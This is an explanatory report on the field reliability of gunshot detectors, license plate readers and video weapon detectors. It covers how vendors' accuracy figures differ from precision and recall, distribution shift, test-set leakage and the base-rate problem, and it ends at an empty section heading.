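# Reliability of surveillance AI outside its test conditions: gunshot, license plate and video detection

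## How alerts are produced and how their accuracy is stated

Gunshot detectors, automated license plate readers and video weapon detectors analyze sound or images and alert staff or police when they find a target. A gunshot detector uses microphones to pick up street noise and reports the time and place of a suspected shot. A plate reader extracts the characters on each plate from photographs of passing vehicles and sends an alert when they match an entry on a hot list, the list of wanted plates. A video weapon detector analyzes security camera footage and outputs an image of what may be a gun. All three rely on machine learning, which means developers fit the software to large numbers of labeled recordings or pictures instead of writing rules that describe a shot or a gun.

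Some of these networks are large. New York City has more than 2,000 gunshot sensors, and the public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, run weapon detection on over 7,000 cameras. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier of plate readers, advertises more than 20 billion plate readings a month, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm involved in lawsuits against such networks.

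Suppliers publish much higher accuracy figures than those in their customers' records. SoundThinking advertises 97% for its gunshot detector, ShotSpotter, and Flock has claimed between 93% and 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. In the months sampled for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, only 8% to 20% of ShotSpotter alerts were confirmed as shootings, and the Roseville Police Department in California found that 29% of its plate alerts were correct. Part of such a gap can come from the rarity of the targets and from distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. But much of it arises because the percentages are calculated with different numerators and denominators.

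### From sensor to response

When there is a loud bang on a street in Brooklyn, the sound reaches several microphones at slightly different times, and the software uses the differences to work out where it began. A classifier, the part of the software that sorts inputs into categories, then scores how closely the recording resembles gunfire. Recordings that score above a set value, called the threshold, go on to the next stage, and the software usually drops the rest without notifying anyone.

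Employees at SoundThinking's review centers then listen to the recording, look at its waveform and either publish the incident as gunfire or dismiss it, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot. A published incident goes to the New York Police Department's Operations Division, then to the precinct and to officers' phones. Officers drive to the spot and look for casings, victims and witnesses. Their record classifies the alert as confirmed if they found evidence of a shooting, unfounded if they found a harmless cause such as firecrackers, or unconfirmed if they found no evidence either way.

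Plate readers follow the same process, with the added step of checking each plate against a list. The UK government's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) distinguish a "read", the system's interpretation of a plate, from a "hit", the report that a read matches a plate on a list. For fixed cameras, the standards allow four seconds from read to alarm. In Roseville, a dispatcher then compares the photograph with the hot list entry and asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the vehicle. An officer must also check the physical plate before any stop. For video, Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes a similar check. The Omnilert detector flags an object with the characteristics of a firearm, and trained safety staff validate or cancel the alert. Only a validated alert is supposed to reach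 the police.

Where to set the alert threshold depends on who reviews the alerts. ZeroEyes, a vendor of video weapon detection, says it prioritizes catching guns over avoiding false alarms because its analysts filter out the false alarms before alerting customers. This design is reasonable if the analysts filter accurately. Human review is in effect a second classifier, with its own, less precisely defined threshold. The Associated Press described a confidential ShotSpotter operations document that told reviewers to consider, among other things, whether the audio pattern resembles "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they feel completely certain of gunfire. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert at Montana State University who reviewed the document, told the AP that some recordings are obvious but that with others "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

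Every alert is recorded, whether right or wrong, but a missed target is recorded only if somebody reports it another way. The *Best Practices Guide for Improving Automated License*, from AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle agencies, describes a study with the police of Mesa, Arizona, in which automated readers increased the number of plates read more than eightfold. The study could not measure how many wanted vehicles the software missed by misreading their plates.

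### Four outcomes and four measures

Each event a detector examines has one of four outcomes. A hit is a real target that triggers an alert, and a miss is a real target that triggers no alert. A hit in this sense is always correct, whereas what British plate-reader systems call a "hit" may be wrong. A false alarm is a harmless event that triggers an alert, and a correct silence is a harmless event that triggers no alert.

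In an invented example, a city's microphones pick up 10,000 loud noises, of which 100 are gunshots and the rest are fireworks, backfiring cars and construction work. The detector catches 90 of the gunshots and raises 198 false alarms.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless noise | 198 false alarms | 9,702 correct silences | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

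Four common measures come out of this table:

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | share of all events that the system classifies correctly | (90 + 9,702) / 10,000 | 97.9% |
| Recall | share of real targets that the system catches | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Precision | share of alerts that are right | 90 / 288 | 31% |
| False alarm rate | share of harmless events that trigger an alert | 198 / 9,900 | 2% |

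All four results describe the same detector on the same day, so a salesperson could truthfully quote 97.9% and a critical city council member could truthfully quote 31%. The officer driving to the scene needs the precision, which is the chance that there was a shot. A wounded person depends on the recall, the share of real shots that the detector reports.

Overall accuracy is the least useful of the four when targets are rare, because most of what it counts is correct silences. If the city unplugged the detector, it would be silent for all 10,000 noises and correct for 9,900 of them. Its accuracy would be 99%, higher than when it was working. For this reason, Google's guide for developers advises against using overall accuracy wherever one class of event greatly outnumbers the other.

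According to the guide, each measure also holds only at one fixed threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses, and lowering it tends to do the reverse. A buyer therefore needs recall and the false alarm rate measured at the same threshold, because recall from a low threshold and a false alarm rate from a high one don't show how the software performs at either setting.

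Video raises a further difficulty because continuous footage, unlike a series of bangs, does not divide into separate harmless events that can be counted. The workable measure is therefore the number of false alarms per sensor per day. Even a low rate matters, since one false alarm per camera per year across 7,000 cameras is about 19 a day.

### Ground truth

On a real street, unlike in the invented table, someone has to find out which noises were gunshots. The best available record of what happened is called ground truth, and alerts are judged against it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, allows for this difficulty by defining accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true." Much of the dispute over gunshot detection is about which values to accept as true.

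In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), found 47 unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Precision, the share of alerts that were real gunfire, was therefore between 13%, if all the unconfirmed alerts were false alarms, and 95%, if they were all real shots. The range cannot be narrowed using the police records alone.

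In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of accuracy because revolvers do not eject casings, people who fire from cars may take the casings with them, victims leave, and witnesses refuse to talk. This objection is sound, and it means that 13% is a minimum for the share of alerts that were gunfire, not an estimate of it. But it does not show that the 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire. The company attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it said even an untrained listener would recognize as shots, but a few examples chosen by the vendor cannot represent the rest.

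### Several fractions with one name

SoundThinking instead bases its 97% accuracy figure on customer complaints. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company commissioned, checked the calculation for 2019 to 2021 and arrived at 97.69%. It counted four kinds of error: alerts without gunfire, gunfire that the system detected but did not publish, gunfire that it never detected, and locations off by more than 25 meters. An error counted only if a client reported it and ShotSpotter's own review agreed. The University of Michigan (2022) pointed out that this method treats an alert as a false positive only if police have evidence that the sound was something else. Under this method, the 771 unconfirmed alerts of June 2023 would all count as correct.

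Edgeworth tested whether clients that rarely report errors distort the result. Excluding the clients with the lowest reporting rates changed the measured accuracy by less than one percentage point. But this test compares clients with one another, so it cannot detect an error that nearly all of them fail to report because their officers found an empty street. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that the company's accuracy claims have no proper scientific basis because the company largely skipped the validation testing and error analysis expected of a forensic method.

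The same audit's "false positive rate" of 0.36% is also easy to misread. Google's guide and most textbooks use that term for the false alarm rate, which here would be false alarms divided by all harmless noises. Edgeworth instead divided by published alerts. In the invented table, dividing false alarms by alerts gives 198 out of 288, or 69%. That figure would fall to about 0.36% only if the police reported just one of the 198 false alarms.

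New York's contract uses another measure, requiring ShotSpotter to detect and locate 90% of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area. This is a recall requirement, and SoundThinking's letter calls it a "90% accuracy rate." The formula divides published alerts by the sum of published alerts, missed shootings and shootings wrongly dismissed. False alarms count as published alerts in both the numerator and the denominator, so they raise the score. The invented detector would score 288 / 298, or 96.6%. If its false alarms doubled to 396, its precision would fall from 31% to 19%, but its contract score would rise to 98%.

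The formula also depends on somebody noticing the misses. SoundThinking defends unconfirmed alerts by citing a police estimate that 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents are never reported to 911. If that also holds for the shots its sensors miss, most misses never enter the formula. The measure still picks up some failures, as in Manhattan, where the system fell short of 90% in 30 of 41 months up to December 2022. The company attributed the undetected shots to noise, dense building and the type of construction in Harlem.

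Official overviews also mix up accuracy and recall. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology* reports, under the heading of accuracy, that systems detected 72% and 81% of shots in early field studies. Those figures measure recall, so they don't show how many alerts were false.

The most common confusion about plate readers is between readings and alerts. The British standards require most fixed cameras to capture 98% of visible plates and to read 95% of the captured ones correctly. Together, these give a read accuracy of about 93%, which is the share of passing plates read with every character right. Of 100 plates, roughly two yield no reading and five yield a misread, which has at least one wrong character or the wrong state. Only a misread can match a wanted plate by mistake. Flock claims to capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately, but that figure doesn't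 show how many of the other seven are missed and how many are misread. The Institute for Justice counts all seven as misreads, so its estimate of well over a billion inaccurate readings a month may be too high.

Genetec, another vendor, reports several rates from a sample of 1,511 plates. Its newer software captured 98.6% of them and read 97.8% perfectly, with 0.1% false positives. Genetec also counts 99.7% as "fuzzy matchable," meaning the reading was close enough to be found by a search that tolerates small errors. That rate is higher than the capture rate, so it is almost certainly not a share of all the plates that passed.

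Unlike these rates, Roseville's 29% is the precision of alerts, meaning the share that are correct. It is compatible with a read accuracy of 93% because nearly all the plates a camera reads belong to vehicles nobody is looking for, and alerts come only from the few readings, right or wrong, that match the list.

### The classifier and the chain

Of Roseville's 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, 1,011 were misreads, and according to the department none of them led to a stop or an arrest. If so, later checks made up for the inaccurate early stage, but they took staff time. People who check alerts can remove false alarms, but they cannot recover a wanted car that never triggered an alert, and they can also dismiss real alerts by mistake. New York's records for Manhattan in 2022 list between 2 and 11 shootings a month that ShotSpotter's system detected but its reviewers or software then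 dismissed as something else.

The opposite failure occurred at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on October 20, 2025. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert flagged a student who had a bag of chips. Safety staff looked at the image and canceled the alert by 7:06. Up to this point the process had worked as designed, even with the false alarm, and school officials later said Omnilert had worked as intended. But the principal had also received the alert, as a text message with a link. The state's inspector general for education found, according to The Baltimore Banner, that the principal opened the video, enlarged the image and did not notice the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student.

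The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. Neither recommendation changes the classifier. A test on labeled images could not have revealed this fault, but a drill covering every step from the camera's detection to the police response might have.

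## Why a test set can overstate accuracy in the field

Developers measure a detector's accuracy on a test set, a collection of recordings or pictures that people have already labeled with the right answers. The score predicts a customer's results only if the test was fair and the customer's streets produce similar examples in similar proportions. Otherwise, the score is usually too high, though by widely varying amounts. In published experiments on plates and vehicles, moving to new conditions lowered scores by anywhere from one percentage point to more than forty.

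### Three kinds of distribution shift

The most familiar kind of distribution shift is a change in the inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. A license plate has the same characters at midnight as at noon, but the night image has more noise, headlight glare or the flat gray of an infrared camera. Rain, dirt and a steeper camera angle also change the image but not the correct reading. Between tall buildings, a gunshot reaches a microphone once directly and then again as echoes, so a classifier trained on recordings from open ground receives a different waveform.

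The mix of events can also change while each kind of event stays the same (label shift). In July, fireworks add thousands of harmless bangs. If they doubled the harmless noises in the previous section's invented city, and the detector still flagged 2% of them, its false alarms would double. By the earlier calculation, precision would fall to 19%, even though the detector judged each kind of noise as accurately as before. In practice, precision would probably fall further, because fireworks sound more like gunfire than construction work does.

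The third kind is concept shift, in which the same input comes to mean something else. Older Brazilian plates have three letters followed by four digits. The newer design, which Brazil shares with other countries of the Mercosur trade bloc, has three letters, a digit, a letter and two digits. A blurred fifth character that might be an 8 or a B must be an 8 on an old plate and a B on a new one, so a plate reader that learned the old rule will get it wrong on new plates. New car models cause a related problem for software that recognizes makes and models, because its list of categories does not include them. *Veri-Car*, a system that Munoz, Thomas and colleagues (2024) built at JPMorgan Chase, checks whether a vehicle resembles anything in its training data and sends unfamiliar ones to a person for labeling.

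Real changes often combine these kinds. A new plate design usually brings a new typeface and new colors along with its new rules.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Part of the damage from distribution shift is plain arithmetic. If the events that a system examines fall into separate conditions, its field accuracy is the sum, over all conditions, of how often each condition occurs times the accuracy in that condition. An invented plate reader shows the effect:

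| Condition | Read accuracy | Share of test set | Share of field traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clean plate | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Night | 90% | 8% | 35% |
| Dirty or angled plate | 70% | 2% | 15% |
| Overall read accuracy | | 97.7% | 91.5% |

Overall accuracy is 0.90 × 99% + 0.08 × 90% + 0.02 × 70% = 97.7% on the test set and 0.50 × 99% + 0.35 × 90% + 0.15 × 70% = 91.5% in the field. On a road with 10,000 vehicles a day, the system would misread or miss 850 plates instead of the 230 expected from the test, even though the software is the same and every figure in the accuracy column is correct.

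A customer who knows the accuracy in each condition can redo this sum with local traffic. The correction works only if "night" in the test resembles night on the customer's road. If the road is darker and the reader's accuracy there is 80% instead of 90%, overall accuracy drops by another 3.5 points, to 88%. The sum also can't account for a condition missing from the test set, because the test provides no accuracy figure for it.

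Averages can hide a nearly complete failure in one condition. Laroca, Estevam and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition Through Synthetic and Real Data Fusion*, ran a 2023 version of OpenALPR, a commercial plate reader, on 8,000 images from Brazilian toll booths. The images divide equally into four groups: cars with old plates, cars with new Mercosur plates, and motorcycles with each. OpenALPR read 90.7% of the old plates and 47.8% of the Mercosur plates, but its failures on the Mercosur plates were mostly on motorcycles, whose plates are smaller and carry two rows of characters. It read 95.6% of all car plates, so even if it read every old one, it must have read at least 91% of the new ones. To average 47.8% on Mercosur plates, it can then have read at most about 4% of those on motorcycles. It read 43.0% of all motorcycle plates, so it must have read at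 least 81% of the old ones.

### Faults in the test itself

A test can also be too easy, usually because of data leakage, which means that information from the test set reaches the developers or the software before the test. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Laroca, Estevam and colleagues, 2023) looked for plates that appeared in both the training and the test images of the two most popular plate-recognition datasets. In AOLP, from Taiwan, 47% or 68% of the test images showed a plate that was also in the training images, depending on which customary split researchers used. In CCPD, from mainland China, the share was 19%. Recognition software can score well on these images by memorizing the plates.

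The researchers then trained and tested six readers on new splits that kept the test plates out of the training data. Error rates more than doubled on AOLP. The accuracy of one reader, CNNG, fell from 98.9% to 95.6%, or from one error in about 90 plates to one in 23. Under the other AOLP split, CNNG ranked first with the duplicates and third without them, so the duplicates had also distorted the ranking of readers. On CCPD, a harder dataset with fewer duplicates, average accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 77.6%. These readers are now old, but the mistake is easy to repeat with any dataset in which the same vehicle appears twice.

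Splitting pictures at random into training and test sets can overstate accuracy because pictures from a fixed camera share the same angle, background, lens and compression. If developers set aside a random fifth of the pictures for testing, every camera in the test set has probably contributed to the training set too. The score then measures accuracy on new pictures from cameras used in training, but a city installing the system needs to know how accurate it will be on new cameras. Developers can fix this by holding out whole cameras or sites for testing, and the same rule applies to field trials.

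Developers can also leak information by tuning the threshold on the test data. Suppose that, of all the harmless objects in a weapon detector's test footage, an umbrella gets the highest score, 0.81. If the developers set the threshold at 0.82, the test shows no false alarms. But they picked that value to exclude this particular umbrella, and another one in the field may score 0.85 and set off a false alarm. The usual safeguard is to choose the threshold on a third set of examples, the validation set, before running the test.

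Research papers don't always keep tuning and testing separate. In *BLPR* (2026), Auza Banegas, Calvimontes Vera and colleagues present a reader for Bolivian license plates. They appear to have chosen several of its thresholds using the same street photographs that supply its final scores. Any inflation is probably small, since none of the values they tried changed the overall scores by as much as one percentage point.

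A model can also learn shortcuts, patterns that lead to the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. In the Brazilian toll-booth images, many more plates begin with P than with B or R. Laroca, Cardoso and colleagues (2022) warned in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization in License Plate Recognition* that a plate reader trained only on these images may learn to predict P whenever the first letter could be any of the three. This bias would raise its score on a test set from the same road and lower it in a state where other letters are common.

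Cameras and collection methods also leave patterns in a dataset, sometimes surprisingly strong ones. In *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition*, Laroca, Santos and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to identify which of four datasets a cropped plate image came from. To make this hard, they used only plates of one layout and color, straightened every image, and never put pictures of the same plate in both the training and test data. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the network was right 95.2% of the time for Brazilian plates and 95.9% for Chinese ones. Regional letters on the plates can't explain this, because the network also told apart datasets collected in the same state or province. The experiment establishes that each dataset has a recognizable signature. The researchers plausibly conjecture that plate readers use these signatures, but the experiment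 doesn't establish that.

### Why confidence may not fall with accuracy

A threshold on the software's confidence may not catch the extra errors that occur in unfamiliar conditions, because confidence does not necessarily fall in those conditions. In its last step, a typical classifier scores each of its categories and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. No share is set aside for "none of these", so a character in an unfamiliar typeface has to be assigned to one of the known letters or digits. If it looks much more like a B than like anything else, B receives nearly the whole 100%. Training raises the correct answer's share on the training examples, but does nothing to lower confidence on inputs that the training data does not contain.

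In the dataset-naming experiment, the network's mean confidence was about 98% when it was right and between 74% and 80% when it was wrong. That gap is useful, but an answer with 80% confidence still looks fairly reliable. The test pictures also came from the four datasets used in training. If the network were given a plate from a fifth dataset, it would have to divide 100% confidence among four wrong names.

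Results for the Bolivian plate reader are more encouraging. Its character-level F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.99 on the controlled images and 0.80 on street photographs. On its own, it recognized 85% of the characters on plates seen nearly head-on, but only 39% at steep angles and 38% in low light. Auza Banegas and colleagues added a check that sends a plate to Gemma 3, a slower, general vision-language model, if the reader finds fewer than six characters or if its lowest confidence in a character is less than 15% of its highest. The check sent Gemma 3 about 75% of the plates in the two hard groups and 14% to 19% in the easier ones. With Gemma 3, the system recognized 87% of characters at steep angles and 88% in low light, but the average time per plate rose from 18 to 402 milliseconds.

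So the software did detect many of its own failures, but these failures were easy to detect. At steep angles the reader mostly left characters out, while 87% of those it did report were correct. Bolivian plates have at least six characters, so a shorter reading is obviously incomplete. A full-length reading with one wrong letter reported with high confidence would pass the check. This error is more dangerous for police because the reading can match somebody else's plate on a hot list.

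Per-character accuracy also overstates how often a license plate reader gets the whole plate right. If 90% of characters are read correctly and errors are independent, only about 48% of seven-character plates (0.9 to the seventh power) would be entirely correct. Errors tend to cluster on bad images, so the true share would be higher, though still well below 90%.

### Plate readers on unseen datasets

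In 2022, Laroca and colleagues ran the first broad test of plate readers on unfamiliar data, using 12 readers and nine public datasets from the Americas, Europe and Asia. They first trained each reader on part of every dataset and tested it on the rest. Then they left one dataset out of training, tested on that one, and repeated this for all nine. Average read accuracy fell from 82.4% in the first test to 74.5% in the second. On the AOLP dataset, which researchers had considered nearly solved, with published results above 99%, it fell from 90.8% to 62.7%.

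The systems found plates almost as well on unfamiliar datasets as on familiar ones, with recall of 99.5% compared with 99.9%. They had more trouble reading the characters, and the researchers traced most of the errors to unfamiliar typefaces and to marks such as a coat of arms between the characters or a line beneath them. One character-reading model, CR-NET, improved from 92.2% to 96.1% on a set of European plates when images from the same dataset were left out of its training, because the other training data now included more European plates.

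Those results are now out of date. In January 2026, Laroca and colleagues published a much larger comparison of 16 readers, including nearly all of the earlier ones. They trained the readers on eight datasets and added 700,000 synthetic plates, some assembled from blank templates, some made by shuffling the characters on real plates, and some produced by a generative network. The software also straightened each plate before reading it. On new images from the eight familiar datasets, the readers averaged 96.4%. The researchers then tested them, without any adjustment, on four datasets not used in training. They had removed from the training data the few images that also appeared in one of these four.

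| Unseen dataset | Plates | Average of 16 readers | TRBA, the best reader overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (China) | 2,253 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| OpenALPR-EU (Europe) | 108 | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| CLPD (China) | 1,200 | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| CD-HARD (various regions) | 104 | 61.5% | 76.9% |

Three of the four datasets showed little or no loss. On the European set, the results can be compared directly with 2022, when readers not trained on it averaged 85.1% on the same 108 images. The readers are mostly the same designs, so the gain must come largely from better training data and image preparation. The synthetic plates alone raised TRBA from 90.1% to 96.2% on CLPD.

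CD-HARD is the exception. Many of its plates are steeply tilted, and they come from places such as Dubai and New South Wales, whose layouts were not in the training data. Its effect on average accuracy depends on how the data is weighted. The plate readers average 87.7% on unseen data if each dataset counts equally, and 96% if each plate does.

Some of the readers, called multi-task models, use a shortcut and learn which characters to expect at each position on the plate, while Fast-OCR finds the characters one at a time. On the familiar datasets a multi-task model beat Fast-OCR by 97.1% to 94.6%, and on PKU the two were level. On CD-HARD, where the expected sequences no longer applied, Fast-OCR was ahead, 69.2% to 54.8%. A buyer who relied on the familiar test would have picked the reader that was less accurate on new layouts.

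### Unseen cameras

Datasets differ from one another in many ways at once, including country, camera and year. In *LPLCv2*, Wojcik, Machoski and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the camera alone. Their images come from more than 700 traffic cameras in the Brazilian state of Paraná, some of them faulty, and were taken by day and night, partly in rain. The task was to sort plates into four grades of legibility, from perfect to illegible, which is easier to get nearly right than reading every character. They trained and tested a network twice on about 34,000 plates, once with each camera's images spread across the training and test data and once with each camera's images in only one of the two. The overall F1 score, averaged so that it equals the share of plates sorted correctly, was 89.2% with shared cameras and 88.2% with unseen ones. For separating only usable plates from unusable ones,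 the scores were 96.6% and 96.2%.

This is good evidence that a new camera doesn't necessarily cause a serious loss of accuracy. But the conditions were favorable. All the pictures came from one state's traffic cameras over three days, and the hundreds of cameras used for training probably included one similar to the new camera.

In the same project, labeling errors affected the score far more than the cameras did. Wojcik and colleagues corrected about 1,800 of the 12,687 legibility labels in an earlier version of the dataset, and the score rose from 74.5% to 84.4%. A test with wrong labels can therefore understate accuracy. But some of the rise may be artificial, because the researchers consulted the predictions of earlier networks when deciding which labels to change.

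Silva, Remer and colleagues (September 2026) found much larger losses in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*. They combined 84,835 vehicle images from seven Brazilian datasets and divided them into pictures from fixed traffic-monitoring cameras and pictures from more varied sources. Networks had to decide whether a vehicle faced forward or backward, whether enough of it was visible to identify the make and model, and whether its color was recognizable. On the color question, EfficientNetV2, the strongest of the four networks overall, was right 93.5% of the time when trained on all sources, but only 67.2% of the time on the more varied pictures when trained only on those from traffic cameras.

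Accuracy also depended on which pictures the network was trained on. For front and rear views, a network trained on surveillance pictures scored 99.2% on non-surveillance pictures, but one trained on non-surveillance pictures scored 79.2% on surveillance pictures. Part of the reason may be that about a quarter of the non-surveillance pictures come from two datasets in which every vehicle faces the same way, so a network could learn to recognize the dataset instead of the front of a car.

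The visibility task shows how overall accuracy can hide a loss. Accuracy stayed at about 97% between the test on mixed sources and the test on unfamiliar ones, while the F1 score for vehicles too hidden to identify fell from 85% to 48%. Such vehicles make up 16% of the surveillance pictures but only 2.4% of the others. Software that called every vehicle identifiable would have scored 97.6% on those other pictures, slightly better than the trained network. Part of the fall in F1 is due to this rarity, because precision drops when a class becomes rarer even if the network recognizes it equally well.

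### What separates large losses from small ones

Whether test data is "unseen" is a poor guide to how well software will read it. PKU and CD-HARD were equally new to the 16 plate readers, but the average scores were 98.8% and 61.5%. Accuracy depends more on whether the new data lies within the range of the training data. Images from an unfamiliar camera usually do if the plate layout is familiar, but plates with an unfamiliar layout usually don't. On CLPD, several of the remaining errors involved the green eight-character plates of Chinese electric cars, which were missing from the training data. When Laroca and colleagues added a dataset that contains these plates, TRBA's accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.3%.

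Breadth of training seems to explain much of the rest. Losses were small for systems trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic plates or on images from hundreds of cameras. Silva and colleagues, by contrast, trained on three or four datasets at a time and deliberately left out the artificial variations in lighting and angle that developers normally add. The Bolivian reader was trained to recognize characters on 520 plates from a single country. When its developers tested the full system on three Brazilian datasets, the average similarity between its readings and the true plates fell from 90% to between 75% and 77%. Poor pictures are a separate cause of loss, but a second model recovered most of the characters that the Bolivian reader missed at steep angles and in low light, so the pictures must still have contained the information needed to read them.

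No experiment varied layout, breadth of training and picture quality one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The evidence is also narrow, because Rayson Laroca and David Menotti, two computer scientists in Paraná, co-wrote nearly all of these studies, and most of the plates are Brazilian or Chinese. The 2026 comparison tested its plate readers on only 106 plates from its two American datasets, and the three unseen datasets with high scores come from Europe and China. American states issue many plate designs, often with pictures behind the characters. For a department such as Roseville's, where misreads caused most of the alerts, the weak result on unfamiliar layouts may be more relevant than the three strong ones.

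## Why most alerts can be wrong when the target is rare

Most of a detector's alerts can be wrong even if its recall and false alarm rate are the same on the street as in the laboratory. This can happen when the base rate, the share of targets among everything the system examines, is low. If nearly all the noises, plates or people that pass a sensor are harmless, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are targets.

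### The precision formula

Let r be the recall, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate. Among N events there are bN targets, of which the detector catches rbN. The remaining (1 − b)N events are harmless, and f(1 − b)N of them set off false alarms. Dividing hits by alerts cancels N:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In the invented city, 100 of 10,000 loud noises were gunshots, and the detector had a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The share of alerts that are correct is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%, as before. In the next table, only the number of gunshots changes.

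| Gunshots per 10,000 noises | Hits | False alarms | Precision | False alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 0.91% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4.3% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.4% | 0.009% |

With 10 gunshots instead of 100, precision falls from 31% to about 4%, though the classifier classifies each noise exactly as before. Precision will therefore fall if a city reduces gun violence or extends its sensors from the most violent districts to quieter ones. Plate readers have a similar problem, since a few of the many cars police aren't looking for match a hot list by chance.

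The last column gives the false alarm rate, f, at which half of all alerts are right. Hits then equal false alarms, so f = rb / (1 − b). For 10 gunshots in 10,000 noises, f would have to be 0.09%, or nine false alarms instead of 200. Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 10 gunshots would raise precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

Security engineers have long known this. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. If the detector caught every attack and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alerts would be real. If it caught only 70% of attacks, that share would fall only to 58%. But at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, staff would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alerts would be real.

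Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a trial weapon detector, which looked for disturbances in Wi-Fi signals, because it kept flagging binders and water bottles. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was nowhere near that, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Even that goal looks too modest. If the detector had reached 95% recall with a 5% false alarm rate, and one student in 1,000 carried a weapon, 98% of its alerts would still have been false.

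### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce false alarms, but it also makes the software miss more real targets. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) give unusually complete figures for these misses in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*. Their software searches satellite radar images for a type of large wave that travels beneath the sea surface, and experts check what it finds. About one image in 20 shows such a wave.

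| Threshold | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 96.3% | 26,472 | 19.2% |
| 0.80 | 81.8% | 6,193 | 46.4% |

These rates imply that raising the threshold meant missing about 950 more waves but avoiding about 20,300 false alarms, or about 21 for each wave lost. That trade-off is good for oceanographers, because the satellite returns to the same place every 12 days and they can detect later waves, but a school may have only one chance to detect a gun at the door.

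Schools that use the Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner, make this choice when they set its sensitivity. Higher sensitivity means a lower threshold. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which accused Evolv of deceptive advertising, a scanner at one school in October 2022 missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, as Gizmodo reported from the FTC's court filing.

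Evolv has advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, so that fewer laptops and binders go through the scanner. This should cut false alarms without changing the threshold, but it takes staff, and Evolv had advertised staff savings as a reason to buy the scanner.

### Why tests with many targets hide the problem

Developers have a good reason to fill their test sets with targets. At one gun per 10,000 pictures, they would need a million pictures to include 100 guns. But a test set rich in targets makes precision look much better than it will be in use. If the invented gunshot detector is tested on 100 gunshots and 100 harmless noises, it raises 90 correct alerts and two false alarms, for a precision of 98%. On the street, with 10 gunshots in 10,000 noises, the same detector's precision is 4%.

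Such a test also measures the false alarm rate poorly, because it contains so few harmless events. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 2% has about a 13% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 harmless noises. A rate of 0.09% would make half the alerts right in the quieter city, but it is hard to distinguish from a rate ten times higher in a test this small, because both usually produce zero or one false alarm.

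Another common summary, the ROC curve, plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Neither rate depends on how common the targets are, so the curve doesn't either. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier's precision falls from 94.4% when half the cases are positive to 47.2% when 5% are, but its ROC curve stays the same.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real data. Their detector used sudden moves in stock index futures prices to identify economic announcements, and they could check each detection against official release dates. Precision was 100% on a list of dates that all had a Federal Reserve announcement, since no false alarm was possible. It was 91% on a list where 82% of the dates had a jobs report, and 18.3% on a third list, where 10.5% of the dates had an inflation report.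 Averaging the first two results gives an estimate of 95.5% for the third list, while the precision formula, with that list's recall and base rate, gives 17.7%.

But the formula corrects only for rarity. Pinelo and colleagues later built a better wave detector and tested it at one fixed threshold. Its precision was 99.6% on a test set with equal numbers of wave and non-wave images and 92.7% on one where 5% of the images had waves. In live use, precision was 79.4%, and recall fell to 66.9%, below the researchers' recall target of at least 80%. They concluded that the software separated waves from other images less well in the live stream than in the test. A buyer who corrects a vendor's figures for the local base rate should still expect some loss of performance from distribution shift.

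### New York's weapons scanners

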